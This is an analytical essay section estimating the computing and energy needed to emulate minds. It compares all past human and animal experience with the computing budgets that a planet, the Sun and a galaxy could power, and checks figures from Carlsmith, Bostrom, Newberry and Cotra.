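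Synapses usually take more computation than neurons, and how much they take depends as much on the program as on the biology. Most simulators update every synapse every tenth of a millisecond, even when no spike has arrived. For 10^14 synapses, that is 10^18 updates per second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, so at one spike per second it needs 10^14 updates per second. The real saving is smaller because managing the events takes computation and detailed neuron models still need continuous updating, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to reach a few orders of magnitude.

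A similar choice explains the high estimate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. The paper multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations, and then by the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Real neurons rarely come near that rate.

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Another group simulated a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K computer, which was capable of 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and each simulated second took 578 seconds. In that time the machine could have performed 6.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, thousands of times Carlsmith's central figure for running an entire brain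 for one second. Chips in these machines are idle much of the time while data moves from memory or between chips, so the computing capacity used in such a run reflects the limits of 2020s computers more than the minimum a brain requires.

Neither model copies any actual person's brain, because nobody has mapped one at the level of synapses. Researchers do have complete wiring diagrams for the nematode *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. Simulated worms with simulated bodies reproduce some specific behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce known activity in some of its circuits. A simulation of either animal's brain would fit on one modern graphics processor, at least if the simulated neurons were fairly simple. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It suggests that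 emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade.

Such an emulation would be the first real test of how much detail is necessary. If a fly built from simple neurons behaves like a fly in situations its makers never fitted it to, the upper half of the range will look much less likely. Emulations so far have shown that models that need little computation will run, but not whether they are good enough.

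### Twenty watts

Estimating the energy a mind needs from the brain's power consumption requires none of these translations. However a brain produces experience, it uses about 20 joules per second. A year of human experience therefore takes 6.3 × 10^8 joules, or 175 kilowatt-hours.

The brain's use of 20 watts shows what physics allows, not what engineers can achieve. Using that figure for a digital mind assumes that a future machine can be as efficient as a brain. Nvidia's B200 chip gives some idea of the gap. By Shiller's figures, it draws 1,000 watts and has a peak rate of 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

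| Operations per second for one mind | Basis | Power on a B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 2 watts |
| 10^14 | Moravec's retina | 22 watts |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 220 watts |
| 10^17 | top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 22 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | enough, with over 90 percent probability, according to Carlsmith | 220 megawatts |

If the 10^15 estimate is right, the brain is about eleven times as efficient as the chip. Shiller estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by around 40 percent a year, which would close that gap in about seven years if it continued. If 10^14 is right, the chip is already almost as efficient as the brain. The chip figures assume peak speed and leave out cooling and time spent waiting for memory, so real machines are less efficient.

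Physics also links operations to watts. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, which is called the Landauer limit. A brain running on 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, and if every operation erases at least one bit, it can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks matching a brain is unlikely to take more computing than such a bound allows.

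The roadmap's figure of 10^30 operations per second is far above it. A conventional computer running at that rate would draw at least 3 gigawatts, even if each operation erased only one bit and wasted no energy. A brain can still run on 20 watts because simulating molecules can take vastly more energy than being made of them. If experience did depend on molecular detail, a civilization could build devices that behave physically as neurons do, or grow nervous tissue, instead of simulating it. The tissue would need feeding, and a whole human body at rest uses about 100 watts, so the power required might be several times 20 watts, but not a hundred million times. The energy figure is therefore more robust than the operation count, although a civilization that grew brains would no longer be running minds on its computers.

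### The cost of human history

The high estimate of past human experience, 3.67 trillion life-years, is about 1.2 × 10^20 person-seconds. At 10^15 operations per second, reproducing all of it takes 1.2 × 10^35 operations. The better estimate of 2 trillion life-years gives 6 × 10^34, which makes no practical difference. Replacing 10^15 with Carlsmith's plausible range for a brain gives between 10^33 and 10^37 operations for the high estimate.

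With the same 10^15 operations per second for each brain, Bostrom's assumptions about the past give 1.5 × 10^35 operations, only a quarter more. That is near the top of the range in his published article (10^33 to 10^36) and just above the range in the draft (10^32 to 10^35), even though 10^15 is near the bottom of his range for a brain. Arithmetic errors in both versions explain the mismatch.

At 20 watts each, human brains have used 2.4 × 10^21 joules over all of history. The world now generates around 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 × 10^20 joules. If machines were as efficient as brains, 22 years of that output would power as much computation as every human brain so far has done.

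These figures cover only running minds. Creating the first one would take more computation, perhaps a great deal more. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that takes 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture but took 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. If the same ratio held between training a mind and running it for one second, training would take as much computation as running the mind for 32 years. Even a million times that would be small next to the computation needed for trillions of life-years, provided that copies of a trained mind count, which is a question for later.

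### The cost of animal history

For animals the published totals differ by ten orders of magnitude. Almost all of that comes from the price of a neuron.

In a report on when AI might match human abilities, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing animal nervous systems have done since they first evolved. Nuño Sempere quotes the calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra assumes that 10^21 animals are alive at any time and that each runs at 10,000 FLOP/s, her figure for a nematode, which gives 10^25 FLOP/s for the planet. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 FLOP.

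Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked how much computing it would take to evolve intelligence again inside a computer. They assumed 10^25 neurons active over a billion years and considered several neuron models. Their range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s is the speed a machine would need to simulate the billion years in one year, so the total number of operations is that speed multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year. The low end seems to be a mistake, because their least demanding model, which treats whole groups of neurons together at 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, gives a minimum of 10^34 FLOP/s.

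The table puts these estimates in the same form. Its second row applies the human figure per neuron (10^15 FLOP/s divided by 86 billion) to every neuron in the history of animal life, using the total of 1.1 to 6.8 × 10^32 neuron-years.

| Estimate | Neuron-seconds | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 3 × 10^39 | 33 | 10^41 |
| All neurons at the human price | 3.5 × 10^39 to 2 × 10^40 | 12,000 | 4 × 10^43 to 2.5 × 10^44 |
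| Shulman and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 3 × 10^41 | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | 3 × 10^41 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin–Huxley | 3 × 10^41 | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, many compartments | 3 × 10^41 | 1.2 to 12 billion | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom's count of neuron-seconds is 15 to 90 times what the neuron-year total implies. They deliberately estimated high, giving all 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, though most of the animals in that count are far smaller, and then multiplying by ten to cover everything else. Correcting this would lower each of their totals by one or two orders of magnitude. The remaining differences are all in the third column. For example, a total near 10^48 requires both their high count and a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron that ever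 lived.

Cotra's total of neuron-seconds is close to the lower neuron-year total, so the roughly 400-fold gap between 10^41 and 4 × 10^43 comes almost entirely from her assumption that a worm's neuron needs a 350th of the computation of a human one. That assumption is reasonable if computation depends on the number of synapses. The whole worm has about 7,000 connections, or 23 per neuron, while a human neuron has 1,000 to 12,000. At one operation per connection per second, the worm needs 7,000 FLOP/s, close to Cotra's 10,000. The larger animals in the total have more connections per neuron and would need more computation for each, so the true figure on this basis is somewhat above 10^41. Treating every neuron as human gives about 10^44, which is a fair ceiling as long as simple neuron models are enough.

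Rerunning everything has the advantage that the computation required doesn't depend on how much each animal matters, because a computer that reran every neuron would reproduce whatever suffering there was. Giving animals more weight increases the total of past suffering, and it can also reduce the computation needed to create a given amount of new suffering. If every animal counts as much as a human, the past contains 5 × 10^29 life-years instead of a few trillion. But each year of simulating a nematode, at 10,000 FLOP/s, then also counts as a full life-year. Matching the past would therefore take 1.6 × 10^41 FLOP, almost the same as Cotra's total.

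Energy use gives a looser upper limit. At the human rate of 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron, all animal neurons so far would have used between 8 × 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 joules. This estimate is too high, because the neurons alive today would need 70 to 230 terawatts at that rate, while all plants and algae store energy at only about 100 terawatts, most of which never reaches an animal. Neurons in very small animals must use much less power than ours. The error overstates the share of future computing needed, so it doesn't weaken the claim that this share is small.

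### The world around the minds

Sempere objects that Cotra's total counts only the computation done by neurons. Neurons respond to stimuli from an environment, so a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate soil, weather, predators and food, just as a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as its own workings. Sempere doesn't know how much this adds. His low extreme is the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and his high extreme is a planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might overwhelm any existing supercomputer. He reports a comment from Misha Yagudin that an extra 10 percent would be negligible given the uncertainty of the estimate, while a factor of 10^10 would mean the estimate was far too low.

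This is a good objection to Cotra's use of the number. Evolution works by selection, and a crude simulated world might select animals for the wrong traits. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating a world down to its microscopic physics would be utterly infeasible, but they doubt that such a world would be the best setting for evolving intelligence. An artificial environment could test the relevant abilities with far less computation.

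Producing as much experience as the past contained doesn't require simulating evolution or recreating the original lives, which would be impossible because no record exists of what each animal encountered. Each mind would still need something to experience, but for a human-like mind this takes little extra computation. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, a private world as elaborate as Minecraft's would add 0.05 percent. A shared world would add less per inhabitant. Sempere mentions a planned weather computer with 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, as much as 60 brains. Spread over eight billion simulated people, it would add less than a hundred-millionth to the computation their brains require.

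The simulated world doesn't have to respond in much detail either. Bostrom estimates that human senses can take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, so a year of complete sensory input would fit in 400 terabytes, and a computer could play the same recording to any number of minds. The recording wouldn't react when they tried to move, but dreamers have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences with little outside input. A simulated body might be harder to leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether an emulation needs its original body's hormones and chemistry or whether a rough substitute would be enough. Those who want the full chemistry mainly want to preserve a particular person's temperament and identity, which a machine for producing experience wouldn't need to do.

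For very small animals, the simulated environment can take far more computation than the mind. A nematode's nervous system takes 10,000 FLOP/s on Cotra's figure, so giving each worm its own Minecraft would take fifty million times as much computation as running the worm. Anyone who thinks most past suffering took place in the soil should therefore take Sempere's objection more seriously than someone who counts only vertebrates. But a civilization could still avoid most of this computation by keeping millions of worms in the same patch of simulated soil, or by feeding them all the same few recorded stimuli.

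## How much computing a planet, a star and a galaxy can power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing industry, estimates the world's stock of AI chips from sales data and company reports. The chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI processor, and perhaps 16 million of those were installed and running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At peak, one H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, by the conversion in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so all the chips sold could perform up to 4 × 10^22. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, that is up to 40 million brains, or one for every 200 people alive. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and another year at that pace would bring the total to about 100 million brains by the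 end of 2026.

### A planet

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts for their computing equipment, about a ten-millionth as much. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper in which the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues put the power used by all computers at 2 × 10^-7 of Earth's sunlight. They extended the growth trend and found that computers would need all of the sunlight in roughly a century. That would require power use to double every four and a half years for the whole century, so the result is better read as the latest date the trend could end than as a forecast.

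Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes more modestly that 1% of Earth's sunlight goes to digital minds and that they turn energy into experience as efficiently as brains do. Newberry estimates that this would support about 140 trillion minds. The paper gives 20 watts as the power needed per mind, but the calculation in a footnote uses 12. At 20 watts, the same sunlight would support about 85 trillion minds, still ten thousand times the present population. On Nvidia's B200 chips, at 220 watts per mind, it would support about 8 trillion.

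A civilization that wanted to keep Earth comfortable for people and animals couldn't add much more heat than 1% of the sunlight the planet receives. The electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat. If the electricity comes from solar panels on the ground, most of that heat would have been there anyway, although dark panels absorb more light than the sand or snow they cover. Fusion reactors and satellites that beam energy down from space would add heat. An extra 1% comes to 3.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has only a slightly larger effect, and climate scientists expect a doubling to warm the surface by about 3 °C.

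A civilization of digital minds might not care about that. If it let the whole surface of an Earth-sized planet reach 400 K (127 °C), about the limit for ordinary electronics, the planet would radiate 7 × 10^17 watts, only about four times the sunlight that Earth receives. More powerful reactors wouldn't help, because the planet couldn't get rid of the extra heat.

This is a serious problem for the planet-sized computer in Bostrom's simulation argument, which performs 10^42 operations per second. Even if each operation erased just one bit, using the Landauer minimum energy at room temperature, the computer would need 3 × 10^21 watts, about 17,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth. An Earth-sized ball could radiate that much only if its surface were hotter than 3,000 K, where erasing a bit takes ten times as much energy as at room temperature.

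The explanation is in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which attributes the 10^42 operations per second to a star together with "an associated planet-sized computational structure". The estimate is Bradbury's, and he was describing "Matrioshka brains", computers that surround a star in nested shells. So the computer has the mass of a planet but the power supply of a star, and its matter has to be spread out widely enough to stay cool. A civilization that ran 85 trillion minds on 1% of Earth's sunlight would perform about 10^29 operations per second, ten trillion times fewer than Bradbury's estimate.

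### A star

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about two billion times what reaches Earth. The Landauer limit sets the maximum amount of conventional computing that this power could support.

A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means forcing it into one of them, say 0, whatever it held before. Its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. At temperature T, that requires a minimum amount of heat:

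E = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Dividing the Sun's output by this energy gives 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second.

The 300 in the formula is room temperature in kelvins, so the formula assumes a swarm of computers large enough to radiate the Sun's whole output at that temperature. Such a swarm needs the surface of a sphere with a radius 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which puts it outside the orbit of Mars. At Mercury's distance, the swarm would be at about 630 K and could do half as many erasures. At 30 K it could do ten times as many as at 300 K, but the sphere's radius would have to be a hundred times as large, more than five times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

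An erasure is not a FLOP. Ordinary chips do arithmetic with logic gates, most of which take in two bits and put out one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the output usually doesn't reveal what the inputs were, and the chip has lost information. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes hundreds of gates, and larger numbers take thousands. A circuit that erased only what it had to might need about ten erasures for an addition. The 10^47 erasures could therefore correspond to 10^46 arithmetic operations, or to 10^44 or fewer. (Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle get past the limit altogether.)

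Real hardware is far less efficient than this. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026, reports that the chips counted at the time would draw over 10 gigawatts. That is about 3 × 10^-13 joules for each 8-bit operation, a hundred million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if we allow a thousand erasures per operation, the chips use 100,000 times the minimum. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that data centres draw roughly twice as much power as the chips in them, which doubles the gap.

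Much of the excess arises because chips represent bits by charging and discharging wires, using far more charge than thermal noise could disturb to keep errors rare and signals fast. Laughlin and colleagues think efficiency could improve by a factor of more than 10^7. If efficiency kept improving by 40 percent a year, Shiller's estimate for recent chips, a 10^7-fold improvement would take about 48 years, which is a long time for an engineering trend to last.

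The table shows how much the Sun's entire output could run at different levels of efficiency, with 10^15 operations per second for each mind.

| Hardware | Joules per operation | Operations per second | Minds at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips at the start of 2026 | 3 × 10^-13 | 10^39 | 10^24 |
| As efficient as a brain (20 watts) | 2 × 10^-14 | 2 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Bradbury's figure | 4 × 10^-16 | 10^42 | 10^27 |
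| Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per operation | 3 × 10^-18 | 10^44 | 10^29 |
| Landauer limit, one erasure per operation | 3 × 10^-21 | 10^47 | 10^32 |

Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations per second is impossible for a planet but fairly cautious for a star. It requires hardware about 900 times as efficient as the chips of early 2026, and it leaves enough energy per operation to erase about 130,000 bits.

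### Building the collectors

All of this assumes that someone can capture the Sun's light. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilization might surround its star with collectors. The usual design is now a Dyson swarm, in which each collector follows its own orbit. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out a schedule for building one by taking Mercury apart. They chose Mercury because it is rich in metal, has weak gravity and is close to the Sun. Robots would mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it would become thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto power stations.

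Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. They also assume that half of Mercury's mass is usable and that it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in place.

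Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors generates 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes to lifting material off the planet. That is enough to launch 34 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to about 4 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to less than a millimetre of iron ore. At 4 kilograms per square metre, the usable half of the 5 million tonnes makes nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. Six five-year rounds would turn the original square kilometre into about 10^17 square kilometres, more than the 4 × 10^16 needed to surround the Sun. This rough estimate of 30 years is close to Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 31. In their calculation, most of the mass leaves Mercury in the last four years.

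The schedule looks much too fast. Collectors would have to double in area about every six months, and the mines, launchers and factories would have to multiply just as quickly, using only what Mercury provides. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone in six months.

Waste heat also limits how fast Mercury could be taken apart. Lifting most of the planet in four years would take about 2 × 10^22 watts. If the launchers lost a tenth of that as heat at the planet's surface, the surface would have to radiate almost 30 million watts per square metre and would reach nearly 5,000 K, well above the boiling point of iron. If the same fraction were lost as heat, lifting the material slowly enough to keep the surface at 1,000 K would take about 2,000 years.

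But such a delay would hardly affect the computing budget. If the schedule is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the swarm would take 31,000 years to build, and the Sun has about five billion years left. A more serious concern is that a finished swarm might not last. Collectors on crossing orbits need constant steering. If the steering failed, they would start colliding within about one orbit, or 88 days, because a full swarm leaves almost no empty space between them. The builders could avoid some of these collisions by capturing less of the Sun's light. Newberry's estimate for the Solar System uses only 1% of it.

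A swarm at Mercury's distance would also block Earth's sunlight. The civilization could keep Earth lit by leaving out the collectors that would pass between the Sun and the Earth during the year, which would reduce the swarm's total area by less than a ten-thousandth.

### A galaxy and the reachable universe

Newberry calculates all the figures for larger territories by multiplying the figure for the Solar System. One percent of the Sun's output, at 20 watts per mind, could power about 10^23 minds. The Milky Way has at least 10^11 stars, which brings the number to 10^34. The "affectable universe", meaning everything a civilization from Earth could ever reach or influence, contains 8 billion galaxies, so Newberry multiplies by that number again. Newberry counts a life as a hundred years.

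| Territory | Digital minds at once | Duration in years | Total lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^6 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^23 | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^34 | 10^13 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^44 | 10^12 | 10^54 |

The durations are not quite consistent. In the table, a civilization spread over billions of galaxies lasts a tenth as long as one in a single galaxy, although Newberry argues in the text that the two should last about equally long. Newberry also gives the duration for a single galaxy as 2.5 trillion years, then as 50 trillion a page later. Newberry describes the digital capacities as illustrations of scale, and they are probably best treated as accurate only to within a few orders of magnitude.

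In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom multiplies Bradbury's estimate of 10^42 operations per second for one star by the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. If each brain takes 10^17 operations per second, that would be enough to run 10^38 minds at once.

His 2014 book *Superintelligence* goes further and arrives at 10^85 operations in total:

1. Probes that travel at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range. At 99 percent of the speed of light they could reach about 2 × 10^20. Bostrom continues with 10^20.
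2. A Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun collects about 10^26 watts.
3. Near the Landauer limit, this power supports about 10^47 operations per second.
4. For 10^20 stars, the rate is 10^67 operations per second.
5. A typical star keeps its brightness for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is 10^85 operations.

He converts this into lives by assuming that emulating a brain takes 10^18 operations per second. A hundred-year life then takes about 10^27 operations, which gives a total of 10^58 lives.

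Bostrom offers these numbers as a lower bound, since future computers might run colder, avoid erasing bits or use other sources of energy. But the third step isn't cautious, because it counts each operation as a single erasure and assumes hardware that wastes almost no energy. At a thousand erasures per operation, the total falls to 10^82, and with the efficiency of early-2026 chips it falls to about 10^77. The fifth step assumes that a star as bright as the Sun shines for 32 billion years, about three times as long as such a star can last.

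Energy efficiency also explains most of the difference between Bostrom's and Newberry's estimates. Bostrom's 10^67 operations per second would run 10^49 emulations at once, compared with Newberry's 10^44 minds. Newberry uses a hundredth of the starlight and allows 20 watts per mind, while each of Bostrom's emulations uses 0.003 watts, even though he allows a thousand times as many operations for a brain as Carlsmith's central estimate. Newberry's figure is the better choice for someone who doubts that engineers will ever make computers much more efficient than the brain.

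Physicists have also calculated limits on computing that don't depend on any particular machine. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. He based this on the universe's total energy, because quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinct state to another. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that a civilization could process no more than about 1.35 × 10^120 bits in the future. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a civilization can gather only a finite amount of energy, and space never cools below a temperature slightly above absolute zero, so waiting for it to get colder eventually stops saving energy.

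These limits allow 35 orders of magnitude more computing than Bostrom's total, but they are a poor guide to what anyone could build because Lloyd's count treats every rock and gas cloud as part of the computer.

### What would make the budgets smaller

The total amount of computing is proportional to how long a civilization lasts. One that captures the Sun's light but disappears after a million years uses a five-thousandth of the Sun's remaining output. Newberry assumes that a civilization that settles the Solar System lasts between one million and five billion years, with every duration in between equally likely. The average is then 2.5 billion years, mostly because treating all durations as equally likely leaves only about a one-in-five chance that the civilization ends in its first billion years. If it were instead as likely to last 1 to 10 million years as 10 to 100 million, and so on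 for each tenfold range, the median would be 70 million years, 35 times shorter.

Newberry notes that the method treats all stars as copies of the Sun, but about three-quarters of the stars in the Milky Way are red dwarfs, which are much fainter. The galaxy shines only as brightly as a few tens of billions of Suns, so its stars would power several times fewer minds at once than the table implies. But red dwarfs burn their fuel very slowly. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass gives off about a thousandth as much light but lasts for trillions of years, and over its life it releases roughly as much energy as the Sun does. Dim stars therefore reduce the total computing the galaxy could power over time much less than they reduce what it could power at any one moment.

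Newberry's total of 10^45 lives for the Milky Way is too high because it combines the Sun's brightness with a red dwarf's lifetime. It counts 10^11 stars as bright as the Sun, each shining for ten trillion years, but a star like the Sun lasts about ten billion. Correcting this lowers the total to about 10^42. The same correction lowers the total for the affectable universe from 10^54 to 10^52.

Other civilizations might already be using some of the stars. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* stops at the Virgo Supercluster partly for this reason, because the larger the region, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled parts of it first. Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) modelled civilizations that expand until they meet one another, and estimated that each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Newberry puts the number of galaxies within our reach at 20 billion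 at most, so our share would be between 700 and 200,000 times smaller than that. Other civilizations would still use the remaining stars to power computers, and if those computers can suffer, dividing up the galaxies changes only who is responsible for the suffering.

Not expanding reduces the number of minds the most. In Newberry's table, staying within the Milky Way reduces the number of minds that could exist at once by ten orders of magnitude, staying within the Solar System by another eleven, and staying on Earth by nine more. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that leaving the galaxy would take little energy for a civilization with a Dyson swarm. They estimate that the Sun puts out enough energy in about six hours to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Newberry thinks it would be overconfident to rule out travel between stars, and points to the Voyager probes, which have left the Solar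 System. But the Voyagers would need more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and they carry nothing that could build an energy collector there.

Newberry also considers a very sceptical reader, who gives the Solar System a one-in-10,000 chance of being settled, rules out settlement beyond it and expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds. The paper gives the result as 10^28 expected lives, which must be a mistake. A one-in-10,000 chance of the 10^27 biological lives that Newberry estimates for the Solar System is worth 10^23 expected lives, and such a small share of resources for digital minds adds almost nothing. If digital minds never leave Earth, the corrected figure of 85 trillion at once, sustained for a million years, comes to about 10^20 years of experience.

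## The fraction worked out

The break-even fraction depends mostly on whether the total for past suffering includes animals and whether the power comes from a planet or a star. The fractions below are original calculations from published inputs, except where a source is named. These calculations use s = 1 and r = 1, which means that every past moment counts as suffering and new suffering is as intense as past suffering.

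### Human history

One percent of Earth's sunlight is 1.7 × 10^15 watts. At the brain's 20 watts per mind, it would run 8.5 × 10^13 minds. With the high count of 3.67 trillion human life-years and a budget of one year, the formula gives

f = 3.67 × 10^12 / (8.5 × 10^13 × 1) = 0.043

About 4 percent of a year's computing, or all of it for 16 days, would match all human experience so far. The Sun's whole output would run 1.9 × 10^25 minds, which would match that total in 2 × 10^-13 of a year, or 6 millionths of a second.

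Exceeding all the suffering in history within a year would take 2 × 10^-13 of the Sun's output, which is still 73 terawatts. Fossil fuels, uranium and renewables supply the world economy with 17 terawatts, according to *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy and colleagues, 2025). A longer run would need less power. Over the five billion years that the Sun has left, 734 minds would be enough, using 15 kilowatts, about as much as five electric kettles.

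Today's hardware is far from enough to match human history in a year. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run at most 40 million minds, which would need about 90,000 years to match it.

### Animal history

Including animals raises the total about a billionfold if they are weighted by neuron count. Georgia Ray's neuron-year totals on Eukaryote Writes Blog are equivalent to 1.3 to 8 × 10^21 human life-years. The Sun would need between 35 minutes and 3.7 hours to power that much experience. For vertebrates alone, it would need 5 to 17 minutes.

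The table compares both histories with three power sources. The figure for the Milky Way is based on an assumed brightness of 26 billion Suns.

| | 1% of Earth's sunlight | The Sun | The Milky Way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power in watts | 1.7 × 10^15 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 10^37 |
| Minds at once, at 20 watts each | 8.5 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^35 |
| **Human history** | | | |
| Time at full power | 16 days | 6 × 10^-6 seconds | 2 × 10^-16 seconds |
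| Share of one year | 0.04 | 2 × 10^-13 | 7 × 10^-24 |
| Share of five billion years | 9 × 10^-12 | 4 × 10^-23 | 1.5 × 10^-33 |
| **Animal history, by neurons** | | | |
| Time at full power | 15 to 94 million years | 35 minutes to 3.7 hours | 0.08 to 0.5 millionths of a second |
| Share of one year | impossible | 7 × 10^-5 to 4 × 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-15 to 2 × 10^-14 |
| Share of five billion years | 0.003 to 0.02 | 10^-14 to 10^-13 | 5 × 10^-25 to 3 × 10^-24 |

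For the galaxy, the shares of computing are more meaningful than the running times. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so nobody could switch all its computers on and off together within a microsecond.

Even for a single star, the fraction depends heavily on how long the computing runs. Matching the experience in all of animal history within a year would take up to 0.04% of the Sun's output, which is small but not astronomically small. Spread over five billion years, the same amount of experience would need only 5 to 32 terawatts, roughly a third to twice the world's present energy supply.

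### Where the fraction is not tiny

A civilization that stayed on Earth could easily match the suffering in human history, but not in animal history. With 1% of Earth's sunlight and machines as efficient as brains, it would need 15 to 94 million years to match the animal total, even if it devoted all its computing to suffering. Newberry assumes that digital minds confined to Earth would last a million years, in which case the civilization would fall short by a factor of at least 15.

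The reason is that animals have been living on Earth's sunlight all along. The 8.5 × 10^13 minds would have the digital equivalent of 7 × 10^24 neurons, only 7 to 32 times as many as all the animals now alive. At that rate, matching half a billion years of animal suffering would take millions of years. The fraction is tiny because a star gives a civilization two billion times as much light as the Earth receives.

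More efficient computers could lower the break-even fraction for an Earth-bound civilization, but only up to a point. For it to fall to one in a thousand over a million years, computers would have to produce experience 15,000 to 94,000 times as efficiently as brains do. If a mind takes 10^15 operations per second, each operation could then use only enough energy to erase 70 to 470 bits at room temperature. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes hundreds of logic gates, so ordinary circuits would have little or no energy to spare.

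To bring the fraction of computing down to one in a million, the machines would have to be at least 15 million times as efficient as brains. The Landauer limit allows a factor of only 7 million, even if each operation erases just one bit. A civilization on Earth could still reach one in a million if it used reversible computing, or if a mind that suffers needs far fewer than 10^15 operations per second. Otherwise, the claim that "a tiny share of its computing" would exceed all past suffering is false for a civilization that stays on one planet, at least if most of that suffering was animal suffering.

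### A check from food

The animal figures depend on two uncertain estimates, how many neurons existed in the past and how much power each one used. The energy available from food provides a check that needs neither. Apart from those in a few unusual places such as deep-sea vents, all animals have lived on energy that plants and algae captured from sunlight, so their nervous systems cannot have used more energy than the plants and algae stored.

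Halloy and colleagues estimate that 162,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth and that photosynthesis turns 90 terawatts of it into chemical energy in plant matter. BioNumbers' *Global net primary productivity in terms of energy units* gives 0.21 watts per square metre, or about 107 terawatts for the whole planet. *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014) gives 4.4 × 10^21 joules a year, or 140 terawatts. The last two figures both use about 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, but the BioNumbers figure is based on plants fixing 86 billion tonnes of carbon a year and the 2014 figure on 110 billion.

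At these rates, plants stored between 1.4 and 2.2 × 10^30 joules over 500 million years. The Sun gives off that much in 60 to 100 minutes. The upper figure for animal history, 3.7 hours of the Sun's output, is more than twice the energy that was available as food, because it was calculated as if every animal neuron used as much power as a human one.

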